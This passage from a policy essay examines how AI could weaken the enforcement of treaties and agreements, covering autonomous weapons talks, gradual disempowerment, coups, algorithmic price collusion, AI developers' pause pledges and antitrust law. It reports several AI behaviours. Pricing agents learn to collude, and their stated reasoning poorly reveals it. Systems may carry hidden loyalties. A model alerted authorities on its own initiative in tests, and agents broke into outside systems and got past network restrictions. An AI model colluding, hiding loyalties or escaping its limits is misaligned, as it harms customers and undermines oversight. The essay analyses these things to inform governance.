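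So far, the record looks most like slow, unfinished adaptation. Even Russia accepts that the laws of war apply when software picks the target, and states now share a definition of the weapons under debate. But nothing they have agreed requires an army to change any of its weapons. If that continues, hollowing out seems more likely than displacement or collapse. A commander would still be responsible on paper for every strike, but less and less human judgement would go into the decision.

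AI explains only part of the deadlock. By 2021 the same convention had repeatedly failed to agree on measures against anti-vehicle mines, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes states blocking debate by disputing the rules of procedure and the presence of observers. The consensus rule does not always prevent agreement. States banned blinding lasers under it in 1995, before armies had come to rely on them. Autonomous weapons are much harder to give up. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the United States asked for five more years of talks.

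## States' dependence on soldiers, workers and voters

Soldiers also help enforce the laws of war against their own government, because they can refuse an order or report a crime. Other people at home, including voters, judges, campaigners and civil servants, help enforce other treaties. Advanced AI could weaken all these groups by making the state less dependent on people.

### Enforcement at home

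A leader who breaks a public promise may be punished politically at home, which political scientists call an audience cost. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis between two states as a contest of endurance. At each moment a leader can attack, escalate or back down, and the audience cost of backing down grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. A leader who escalates in public therefore risks this punishment, which helps the other side tell a serious threat from a bluff.

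Fearon's model is about threats, but similar reasoning applies to treaties. A president who has praised an arms treaty on television will look dishonest if they break it, and other governments can take that into account when they sign. The effect may be weak, though. Researchers who looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 found hardly any clear cases, partly because leaders avoid threats that would commit them to act and because voters care more about the policy than about consistency. Dictators can also face audience costs if generals or party bosses can remove them.

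Courts and campaigners can also hold a government to a treaty. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons argued that human rights treaties work largely by giving campaigners something to demand and judges something to apply. She found the biggest effects in countries that were neither stable democracies nor firm dictatorships, where people had a reason to campaign and some chance of winning. When South Africa's government tried to leave the International Criminal Court, an opposition party sued, and in February 2017 a court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval. The government then revoked its notice of withdrawal.

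Insiders sometimes expose violations that foreign governments can't confirm. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and secretly ran a germ weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and told the British about it.

Many armies require soldiers to refuse a plainly unlawful order. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other commanders carried out the crackdown. In August 1991 officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building during a coup by Soviet hardliners, and the coup collapsed within days. The outcomes seem to have differed mainly because the Chinese leadership had other troops to send, while the plotters in Moscow had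 few they could rely on.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over institutions as those institutions stop needing human work and participation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any AI system plotting against people. Their argument goes roughly like this:

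1. Governments and economies serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes and consent.
2. AI can do the work, generate the tax revenue and make consent less necessary.
3. Companies and states that hold back from replacing people lose out to rivals that don't.
4. People may keep their votes and legal rights, but these won't restore the influence they have lost.

The claim that states depend on their people rests mostly on history. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. States still rely on most people paying taxes and obeying the law without being forced to. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and can't mistreat them or their families too badly without risking a coup.

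AI could make governments less dependent on taxing their people. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and spending, a strike by half the country costs it 40% of its revenue. If 90% comes from AI companies' profits instead, and only 10% from those taxes, the same strike costs it 5%. Governments would also need less consent from the public, because AI surveillance could help them stop protests before they grew, and machines could replace police officers who might refuse to break up protests.

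Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make it hard for companies and countries to limit their use of AI. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its economy and army may fall behind its rivals. They therefore see limits on AI mostly as stopgaps.

The claim that states lose out to rivals if they show restraint looks less secure than the other steps in the argument. Countries with high taxes and strong unions have survived decades of competition with countries that have neither. A nuclear-armed state could also fall well behind economically without much risk of invasion. How much a state would lose through restraint depends on the size of the AI advantage, which nobody knows yet, and on whether rivals can use that advantage to take something from it.

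There is a stronger case that people could keep their formal rights but lose their influence. Parliament might still pass the laws, but if AI systems drafted them and advised on what they meant, members could find it hard to do anything except agree. Redistribution wouldn't necessarily help. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests a useful test, which is whether people could take a task back in practice, whatever their legal right to do so. An agency that has let its trained staff go and kept no backup system, for example, may have to leave its AI running even if it has the legal right to switch it off.

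In Sahoo's (2026) simulation, described in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, people irreversibly lose the capacity to govern within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with modest safeguards. These timelines depend on the equations he chose, so they are weak evidence of when this might happen.

### What this would mean for treaties

Kulveit and colleagues write about economies, cultures and states, and discuss treaties mainly as part of the remedy. But if their argument is right, treaties would weaken too.

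A leader has a reason to break a treaty when the gain outweighs the combined penalties from other states and at home. Gradual disempowerment would weaken the penalties at home. This matters less for trade deals, because a country that raises its tariffs hurts its partners, and they can raise theirs in return. But when a government tortures its own citizens, other governments lose almost nothing, so the penalties they impose tend to be small and compliance depends mostly on penalties at home. Human rights treaties would therefore probably lose their force early.

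Bans on secret weapons programmes would also weaken, because fewer people could expose a violation. If each insider has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing a programme in a given year, a programme with 30,000 insiders has about a 26% chance of being exposed that year. If AI did most of the work and only 300 people knew about it, the chance would fall to about 0.3%. These figures treat all insiders alike, but they differ a lot, and Pasechnik knew far more than most. Technical verification would have to make up for the loss of potential whistleblowers.

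Pressure at home doesn't always favour treaties. The US Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, which would have brought the country into the League of Nations. A government that didn't need its voters could keep an unpopular climate agreement that an elected government would abandon. But nobody at home could stop it from leaving later, and its partners would know that when they negotiated.

Kulveit and colleagues say that limits on AI won't work well unless many countries adopt them, which would presumably take an agreement. If voters and officials had to enforce that agreement, it would weaken as they lost leverage over their governments, which is when it would be most needed. So countries would have to negotiate it while people could still make their governments comply, or design it so that other states could enforce it.

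### Norway and Venezuela

Oil-rich states offer a partial test of the argument, because a government funded by oil needs less tax from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite these "rentier states" as evidence that governments become less responsive when they need people less. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia, a rich country where the government spends heavily on public jobs and subsidies. But Saudis have no national elections, and living comfortably with little influence is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

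Norway found its first big oil field in 1969 and remained a democracy whose courts still apply treaties against the government. In October 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that licences for wind farms at Fosen violated the rights of Sámi reindeer herders under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The turbines kept running, so in early 2023 campaigners blocked the entrances to government ministries. The government apologised, and the herders later reached settlements that left the turbines standing. Judges and campaigners got the government to respond, though slowly and incompletely.

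Venezuela was also an oil-producing democracy for about four decades from 1958. Hugo Chávez, who became president in 1999, weakened the courts and concentrated power in his own hands. The country withdrew from the American Convention on Human Rights in 2013. After the 2024 presidential election, opposition volunteers published tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines, which showed their candidate winning by about two to one. Nicolás Maduro claimed victory anyway and kept the army's support.

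Both countries had oil and elections, so oil alone can't explain the difference. When Norway discovered oil, its courts and parliamentary government were long established, while Venezuela's democracy was only about a decade old. Norway also never came to depend on oil in the same way. It saved much of the money in a fund, which pays for roughly a quarter of government spending, and its citizens kept paying high taxes. Studies of many countries disagree about oil's effect on democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a longer period, found in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian.

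Both countries are only partial tests, because oil revenue replaces people's taxes but not much of their work. In December 2002 workers at Venezuela's state oil company joined a strike against Chávez, and output fell by more than two-thirds within weeks. He fired about 18,000 of them and kept production going with soldiers, contractors and retired staff. So even an oil state depended on workers who could halt production. If AI had run the wells and tankers, the strike would have had little effect.

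Evidence from the oil states moderately supports the idea that governments' dependence on their people helps keep them accountable. Norway's case suggests that strong institutions can outlast a partial loss of that dependence. Nobody has seen what happens when a state hardly needs its people.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that would worsen a gradual loss of human power but not feedback that would slow it. People who lose their jobs or their say in politics tend to organise. He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union's worker protections absorbing some of the shock and China's government keeping tighter control over how AI spreads. He thinks serious social conflict is more likely than a smooth loss of power.

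In his historical examples, workers who resisted new technology had mixed results. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines from 1811, lost after the government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. But the studios still needed writers, and a similar strike might achieve much less once studios can do without them.

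The speed of the change therefore matters. If AI replaces people over several decades, they have time to notice and to use the leverage they still have. If most of the change takes five years, laws and unions may not catch up. Jedlička's criticism is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. He also accepts that many people would oppose it because their jobs would depend on the AI industry.

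Voters might also use AI to supervise their governments. An AI system could read every contract and regulation that a ministry publishes, compare them with the country's treaties, and explain any violations it found to anyone who asked. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests at a speed humans can't match. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports using AI to help citizens deliberate, but warns that people who let it form their opinions may get worse at reasoning for themselves, and that chatbots can change how people intend to vote. A delegate from a company that sells to the government might not monitor that government very reliably either.

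AI could make violations much easier to find. That would help in a country like Norway, where officials still respond to judges and protesters, but it would help less where the government could ignore everyone who found out. In Venezuela, the opposition had excellent evidence of who won the 2024 election, and it wasn't enough to remove Maduro.

### Taking power with fewer people

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone intending it, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers deliberate seizures of power. Anyone who seizes power has always needed soldiers to use force and officials to run the country afterwards, and AI that replaced them could let a very small group take over. The paper warns about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the most capable AI.

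Soldiers' reluctance to follow orders helped end martial law in South Korea in 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it on the night of 3 December and sent troops to the National Assembly. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out, which his troops didn't do. Within hours, 190 lawmakers had met and voted unanimously to end martial law. If Yoon had sent machines that followed the order, lawmakers would have had less time to vote, though he would still have faced the crowds outside and opposition from politicians in his own party.

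Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to agree on rules against such uses, check AI systems for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful AI among several institutions. AI systems could also refuse unlawful orders. In tests Anthropic described in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes alerted the authorities or the press to wrongdoing invented for the tests when it was instructed to act boldly. But whoever controls a model can change how every copy behaves by retraining it, which is much easier than replacing 10,000 reluctant soldiers.

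### Does today's AI already damage institutions?

The arguments so far concern AI that can replace most people. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, claim that current AI is enough to destroy civic institutions such as courts, universities and the press. These include many of the institutions that hold a government to its treaties. Hartzog and Silbey say the harm comes from using AI as its makers intend, so preventing misuse would not solve the problem.

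They describe three kinds of damage. People who hand their work to AI lose their skills and stop passing them on to colleagues. Automated decisions hide the rules behind them, as when a patient learns that an insurer has rejected a bill but not why. People who deal with agreeable software also get less practice at disagreeing with each other, and institutions need disagreement to change.

Hartzog and Silbey's most important point for treaties is about courage. They argue that AI, unlike whistleblowers who risk their jobs, has nothing to lose and no motive to challenge a superior. They also cite Petrov's handling of the 1983 false alarm, although they wrongly say he refused to alert his superiors. Their claim that AI can rarely produce original ideas is less convincing, but their point about courage doesn't depend on it.

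Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, asks what they are comparing AI with. According to Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, which summarises his reply, he says they seem to be thinking of how institutions should work rather than how they do. Someone who can't afford a lawyer, for example, has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, mentions that Perlman's school has embraced AI and that Claude helped to draft the reply, though neither fact invalidates Perlman's question. Horwitz himself thinks respect for institutions was already declining, and compares AI to an accelerant poured on a burning house.

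Perlman's question weakens the claim that AI destroys institutions by design. Human enforcement of treaties is often poor, too. The Soviet germ weapons programme had an enormous staff, yet it ran for about 14 years after the convention took effect before Pasechnik described it. A foreign ministry whose lawyers use AI to search treaties might catch more violations. But if the ministry replaced the lawyers with AI, it would lose the people who might object, resign or call a journalist when a minister ignored their advice.

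## Agreements between companies

Competition law also depends on insiders reporting wrongdoing. When rival firms secretly fix prices, investigators often find out because one firm confesses in return for leniency and hands over emails or notes of meetings. Firms that let software set their prices may end up with the same high prices without having made any agreement they could confess to.

### Why matching a rival's price is legal

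The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American law against cartels, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. European Union law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. In both systems, similar prices alone don't break the law. If two petrol stations face each other across a road and one raises its price by two cents, the other's owner can see the sign and do the same. Neither has broken the law unless they arranged it. The US Supreme Court held in 1954 that parallel behaviour alone doesn't amount to a conspiracy.

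The reason is partly practical. Any sensible seller watches competitors' prices, and a judge could hardly order one to ignore them. If the law banned high prices instead, judges would have to decide what the right price was. But the rule also relies on the human-decision assumption that rivals usually need to talk to keep prices high. This holds fairly well for people. Huck, Normann and Oechssler found in 2004 that in laboratory markets, two sellers sometimes colluded without communicating, but groups of four or more hardly ever did.

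### Two programs that learned to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello simulated two firms with similar products. They gave each firm a pricing program that used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. In every period, both programs chose one of 15 prices. Each program remembered only the two prices from the previous period, which had 225 possible combinations. For each combination, it kept estimates of the long-run profit from each price it could choose next. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried a random one, and then updated its estimates. The programs couldn't send messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

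In the main version, a unit cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured collusion as

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is a firm's average profit, π_N its profit under ordinary competition and π_M its profit under the monopoly price. Δ is therefore 0 if the firms compete normally and 100% if they do as well as a monopolist. It came out at about 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

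High prices alone would be weak evidence of collusion, because a program that had never learned to compete might charge them too. So the economists forced one program to undercut the other for one period. The other program then cut its price too, and over the next few periods both returned to roughly their old prices. This retaliation made undercutting unprofitable, which is also how human cartels keep their members from cutting prices.

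The experiment is a seriously limited guide to real markets. The programs needed about 850,000 periods on average to settle down, which would take 97 years at one price an hour. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the simulated rivals would have to resemble the real ones. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) mentions that competitors may also be able to exploit such programs. Some economists also think that part of the effect comes from programs that stop experimenting too early.

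### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied a real market, petrol stations in Germany, after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as how often it changed its prices and how quickly it reacted to its rivals.

In the 2020 version of their study, margins rose by about 9% on average at stations that adopted the software, but did not rise at adopters with no local competitor. In areas with only two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted it and didn't change if only one did. The increase took about a year to appear.

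If the software had simply been better at predicting demand, stations without competitors should have gained as well. The pattern fits programs that gradually learn not to undercut each other. But the economists may have misclassified some stations. They also couldn't inspect the software, so they couldn't tell whether it had learned to collude or its designers had made it cautious about price cuts.

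### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need years of practice, because they start with general knowledge about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put GPT-4 agents into a market much like Calvano's and told them to maximise long-run profit. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods, which is less than two weeks if prices are set hourly. When the researchers added to the instructions that undercutting a competitor usually sells more units, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

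The main objection to these experiments is that their markets are simpler than real ones. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most use identical or nearly identical agents, whereas real firms would have different models, instructions and information. Such differences could break up collusion, since a firm that cares mostly about this month's sales has less to fear from a price war next month. Having many sellers should also make collusion harder. There is strong evidence that software can collude without an agreement, but much weaker evidence about how often it does.

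### Laws on shared pricing software

American courts and legislatures have mostly dealt with a different case, in which competitors use the same pricing software. If the supplier collects confidential data from all of them and recommends prices to each, it can coordinate their prices as a cartel would, without the competitors ever meeting. In November 2025 the US Justice Department reached a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' recent private data in its recommendations.

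Two federal appeals courts have focused on whether hotels pooled confidential data through shared software, according to *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), a survey by the law firm Mayer Brown. In August 2025, one court upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels whose shared software didn't pool their confidential data. In July 2026, the other revived a case against Atlantic City casino-hotels because the plaintiffs alleged that the hotels had fed such data into shared software.

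California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "common pricing algorithms" in every industry. Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains that such an algorithm must have at least two users and use competitors' data. The data can be public, according to Alston & Bird (2025). The law firm Pillsbury distinguishes two new prohibitions. Firms may not use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and nobody may coerce a firm into adopting the algorithm's recommended price.

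A supplier can break the ban on coercion without conspiring with anyone. The other ban still requires an agreement but makes it easier to bring a case. Under the bill, a complaint must make a conspiracy plausible but doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Davis Polk lawyers Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith summarise the change in *AB 325 and SB 763* as "same prohibited conduct, new lower pleading standard". It is unclear whether federal courts will apply the lower standard (Morgan Lewis, *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect*, 2026).

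None of this would cover Calvano's two programs, because each firm had its own program and there was no conspiracy or coercion. If two petrol stations asked the same chatbot what to charge, the chatbot might count as a common pricing algorithm, but prosecutors would still need to prove an agreement. European officials can act on somewhat less. In March 2026 a senior official stressed that a concerted practice or an exchange of information is enough, Mayer Brown reports. Even that standard doesn't cover software that only tracks public prices.

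The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed banning certain pricing methods instead of looking for an agreement. Investigators could simulate a rival's price cut and see whether a program retaliates, as Calvano and colleagues did, a test that would be hard to run on a human manager. Reading a language model's written reasoning would not be enough, because Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models and found that how honestly a model described its reasoning was a poor guide to whether it colluded.

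So the law is adapting fairly well to shared software, but it could lose much of its effect when each firm runs its own program. Price-fixing would still be a crime, yet customers might pay prices as high as a cartel would charge without any firms having agreed on them.

### Promises to pause

AI developers have the opposite problem. They have talked publicly about restraining themselves, but nobody can easily hold them to it. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

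Outsiders would have struggled to detect a breach of the original promise, because Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results. Anthropic drew some criticism for abandoning the promise. A California law now lets the state fine large developers up to $1 million per violation for not following their own published safety frameworks. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so the law does little to stop a company from openly withdrawing a promise.

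Companies paused some training and other work on their models in the summer and autumn of 2026, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After another agent got past network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI paused most other work involving tool use on its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October.

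These pauses are evidence that companies can show restraint despite competition. But each company chose the scope of its pause and could decide when to resume, and outsiders knew what had stopped mainly from the company's own announcements. OpenAI promised only to wait until it was confident in new safeguards, so it is hard to say what would break that promise. The companies were also reacting to harm that had already happened, and a pause before any visible harm would be harder to justify to investors.

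### Evaluators and the White House accord

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to address the problem of detection in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. As a first step, he proposed that each company give a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its stated safety practices and report incidents, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Sam Altman then said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

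Evaluators inside a company could detect breaches that no outsider would see. The consequences of a breach would depend on whom the evaluators may tell and whether the company can remove them. Auditors paid by the company they check can fail to expose wrongdoing, as when Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts for years while earning large fees from it. Removing evaluators would at least be conspicuous, and the company would have to explain it to customers and regulators.

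Rival companies could also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a one-off exercise in 2025. The two later discussed a deal for such testing but dropped it after reaching the contract stage, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026).

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). An auditor might find a breach, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". He could punish a company that broke the accord, for example by withholding government contracts, but he could also do that to a company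 that kept it.

Companies have a mixed record on an earlier set of White House pledges. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the Biden administration from 2023. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. The scores rely on public information, so a company with good but secret security would have scored badly, although a pledge that outsiders can't check does little to reassure a competitor.

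### Could a joint slowdown be illegal?

A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, so Amodei's second step was for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Competition law makes this risky, because an agreement to improve products more slowly can harm customers in much the same way as an agreement to raise prices. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

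Six days after his essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no leaked documents or confidential witnesses and alleges an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They also point to Altman's statement that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption, and to the OpenAI policy chief's confirmation that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. They don't object to any company slowing down on its own, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*.

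The companies could answer that they never agreed on anything specific. Outlook India reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI is a defendant, backed Amodei but said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back releases instead. Supporting an essay is also very different from agreeing to a schedule. The weeks of private talks may matter more than the public statements, depending on what the companies discussed.

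A good motive would not necessarily protect an agreement to slow AI development from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) cites a closer precedent from Europe. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. All three firms could have cleaned the gases better than the law required, but they agreed not to compete on this. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The carmakers' deal made their cars dirtier, while a slowdown might make AI safer, but a slowdown would also be a deal to hold technology back.

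American officials seem unwilling to grant an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it could protect the leading companies from newcomers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also reports that the Justice Department's antitrust chief offered to meet any developer with a concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement that allowed companies to share information about cyber threats. Telling other companies about a newly found flaw in a model would resemble this kind of sharing, but agreeing on a joint limit on training or a common release date would not.

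In November, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found almost no support for Congress creating a special antitrust exemption, though many wanted official guidance. Companies can learn from guidance when an agency won't take action against them, but customers can still sue. An existing law on joint research offers only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

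The legal risk is therefore small for sharing safety information but considerable for a pact to limit the pace of AI development, and it grows as the pact becomes more useful. A vague promise to be careful is legally safe because it binds nobody. A promise to stop at a certain capability if the others do, with inspectors to check, might slow the race, but it would also give a plaintiff very strong evidence of an agreement. Congress could remove the risk by making the limits compulsory. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for such legislation.

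Competition law treats people and software differently. Executives who announce that they will slow down together can be sued within a week, while two pricing programs that learn to overcharge customers may break no law.

### The AGI clause

Companies can bind each other more tightly with an ordinary contract, which courts will enforce. For example, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, its licence covered only technology developed before AGI. OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and its board would decide when it had built one. The aim was to prevent a single investor from controlling such a system.

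The companies changed the arrangement several times:

| Date | How they would establish AGI | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board decides | Microsoft gets no rights to AGI |
| 2023, as The Information later reported | OpenAI's systems can generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft's access ends |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and independent experts verify it | Microsoft stops receiving a share of revenue but keeps its licence to models and products until 2032 |
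| April 2026 | No procedure | Nothing |

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft still said their definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged (Willison, 2026). Two months later they agreed that OpenAI's payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft (2026) says it keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison, a programmer who had followed the AGI clause for years, interpreted the wording about technology progress as ending the clause. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that OpenAI no longer has a formal duty to say whether it has reached AGI.

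Each version had a different weakness. Under the original terms, OpenAI decided whether it had reached AGI and gained by saying it had, while Microsoft had a strong incentive to disagree. Profit is easier to measure, but a company could earn $100 billion from systems that fall well short of AGI, or build AGI and earn much less. A panel of experts would have been more neutral, but it would have had to apply a definition that researchers still dispute, with billions of dollars at stake.

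Contracts can depend on a disputed event if the parties define it precisely enough. Investors buy credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower fails to meet its debts, and a committee from the financial industry decides whether that has happened. In March 2012 the committee ruled that Greece's debt restructuring counted, and sellers paid. The committee had a detailed list of qualifying events and plenty of earlier defaults to learn from, whereas nobody has experience judging whether a system is AGI.

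A treaty that imposed limits "once AGI exists" would run into the same trouble, with governments as the interested parties. Negotiators could instead use a date, an amount of computing power or the result of a particular test, which would be much easier for inspectors to check but less closely tied to the danger. Microsoft and OpenAI chose dates, which made their contract clearer. But if OpenAI builds AGI in 2029, Microsoft will now have a licence to use it, which the original clause was meant to prevent.

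## Keeping agreements when power shifts quickly

Microsoft or OpenAI could have gone to court if the other had broken their contract. States rarely have that option, because no court can make a great power obey. An agreement between them therefore lasts only while each side prefers keeping it to breaking it. AI could change that preference even if people still made every decision. A government that expects to be far stronger in two years has less reason to keep a deal that reflects its strength today. One that expects to be far weaker has a reason to act before its position declines.

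### The commitment problem

A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both sides but one of them will later have reason to break it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated meetings don't help, because the one who is killed can't retaliate.

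Fearon uses the same idea to explain preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before its rival gets stronger. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 a year, such as the income from a disputed sea, and each values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's. The whole stream of income is then worth 10. A war would settle the matter permanently and cost each side 1. The rising state has a 40% chance of winning a war this year and a 70% chance from next year on.

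If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If it waits, it gets at most 1 this year. From next year, it could expect only 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 from a war, so the rising state need not offer it more than that. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, less than the 5 it can expect from fighting now, so the declining state attacks.

Both sides would have preferred a deal. Any permanent split that gave the declining state between 50% and 70% would suit both better than war. But next year the rising state could demand 80%, and its rival would do no better by fighting, so a promise to take less isn't believable. In general, the declining state prefers to fight now if

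d × p₂ − p₁ > c × (1 − d)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is what a war costs the declining state, and d is the weight on the next period. In the example, the left side is 0.23 and the right side is 0.01.

The speed of the shift matters more than its size. If the rising state's chances had gone from 40% to 70% over ten years, at three percentage points a year, the declining state would never have done better by attacking. Powell (2006) gives the general rule that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is whatever remains after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting, which here is 10 − 5 − 3 = 2. The rising state's expected gain from fighting goes from 3 this year to 6 next year (worth 5.4 today), so the shift is 2.4, which exceeds the surplus.

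Economic growth rarely shifts power that quickly. A country that grows by 10% a year while its rival grows by 3% takes more than ten years to double in size relative to that rival.

In this model, neither state has misread the other. The declining state expects worse peace terms, not an invasion. Fearon sees something like this in 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised not to press too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have been tempted to break that promise. Fearon doesn't think this fear alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

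The theory also misses some cases. According to Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, it predicts that rising states will be peaceful because they should want to wait, yet they count Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that fought. A large shift in power is also not enough to start a war. From 1945 to 1949 the United States had the only atomic bombs and expected the Soviet Union to build its own, but did not attack. The United States had few bombs at first, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe, and many American officials found the idea of a surprise attack repugnant.

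### Cooperation when betrayal might bring lasting dominance

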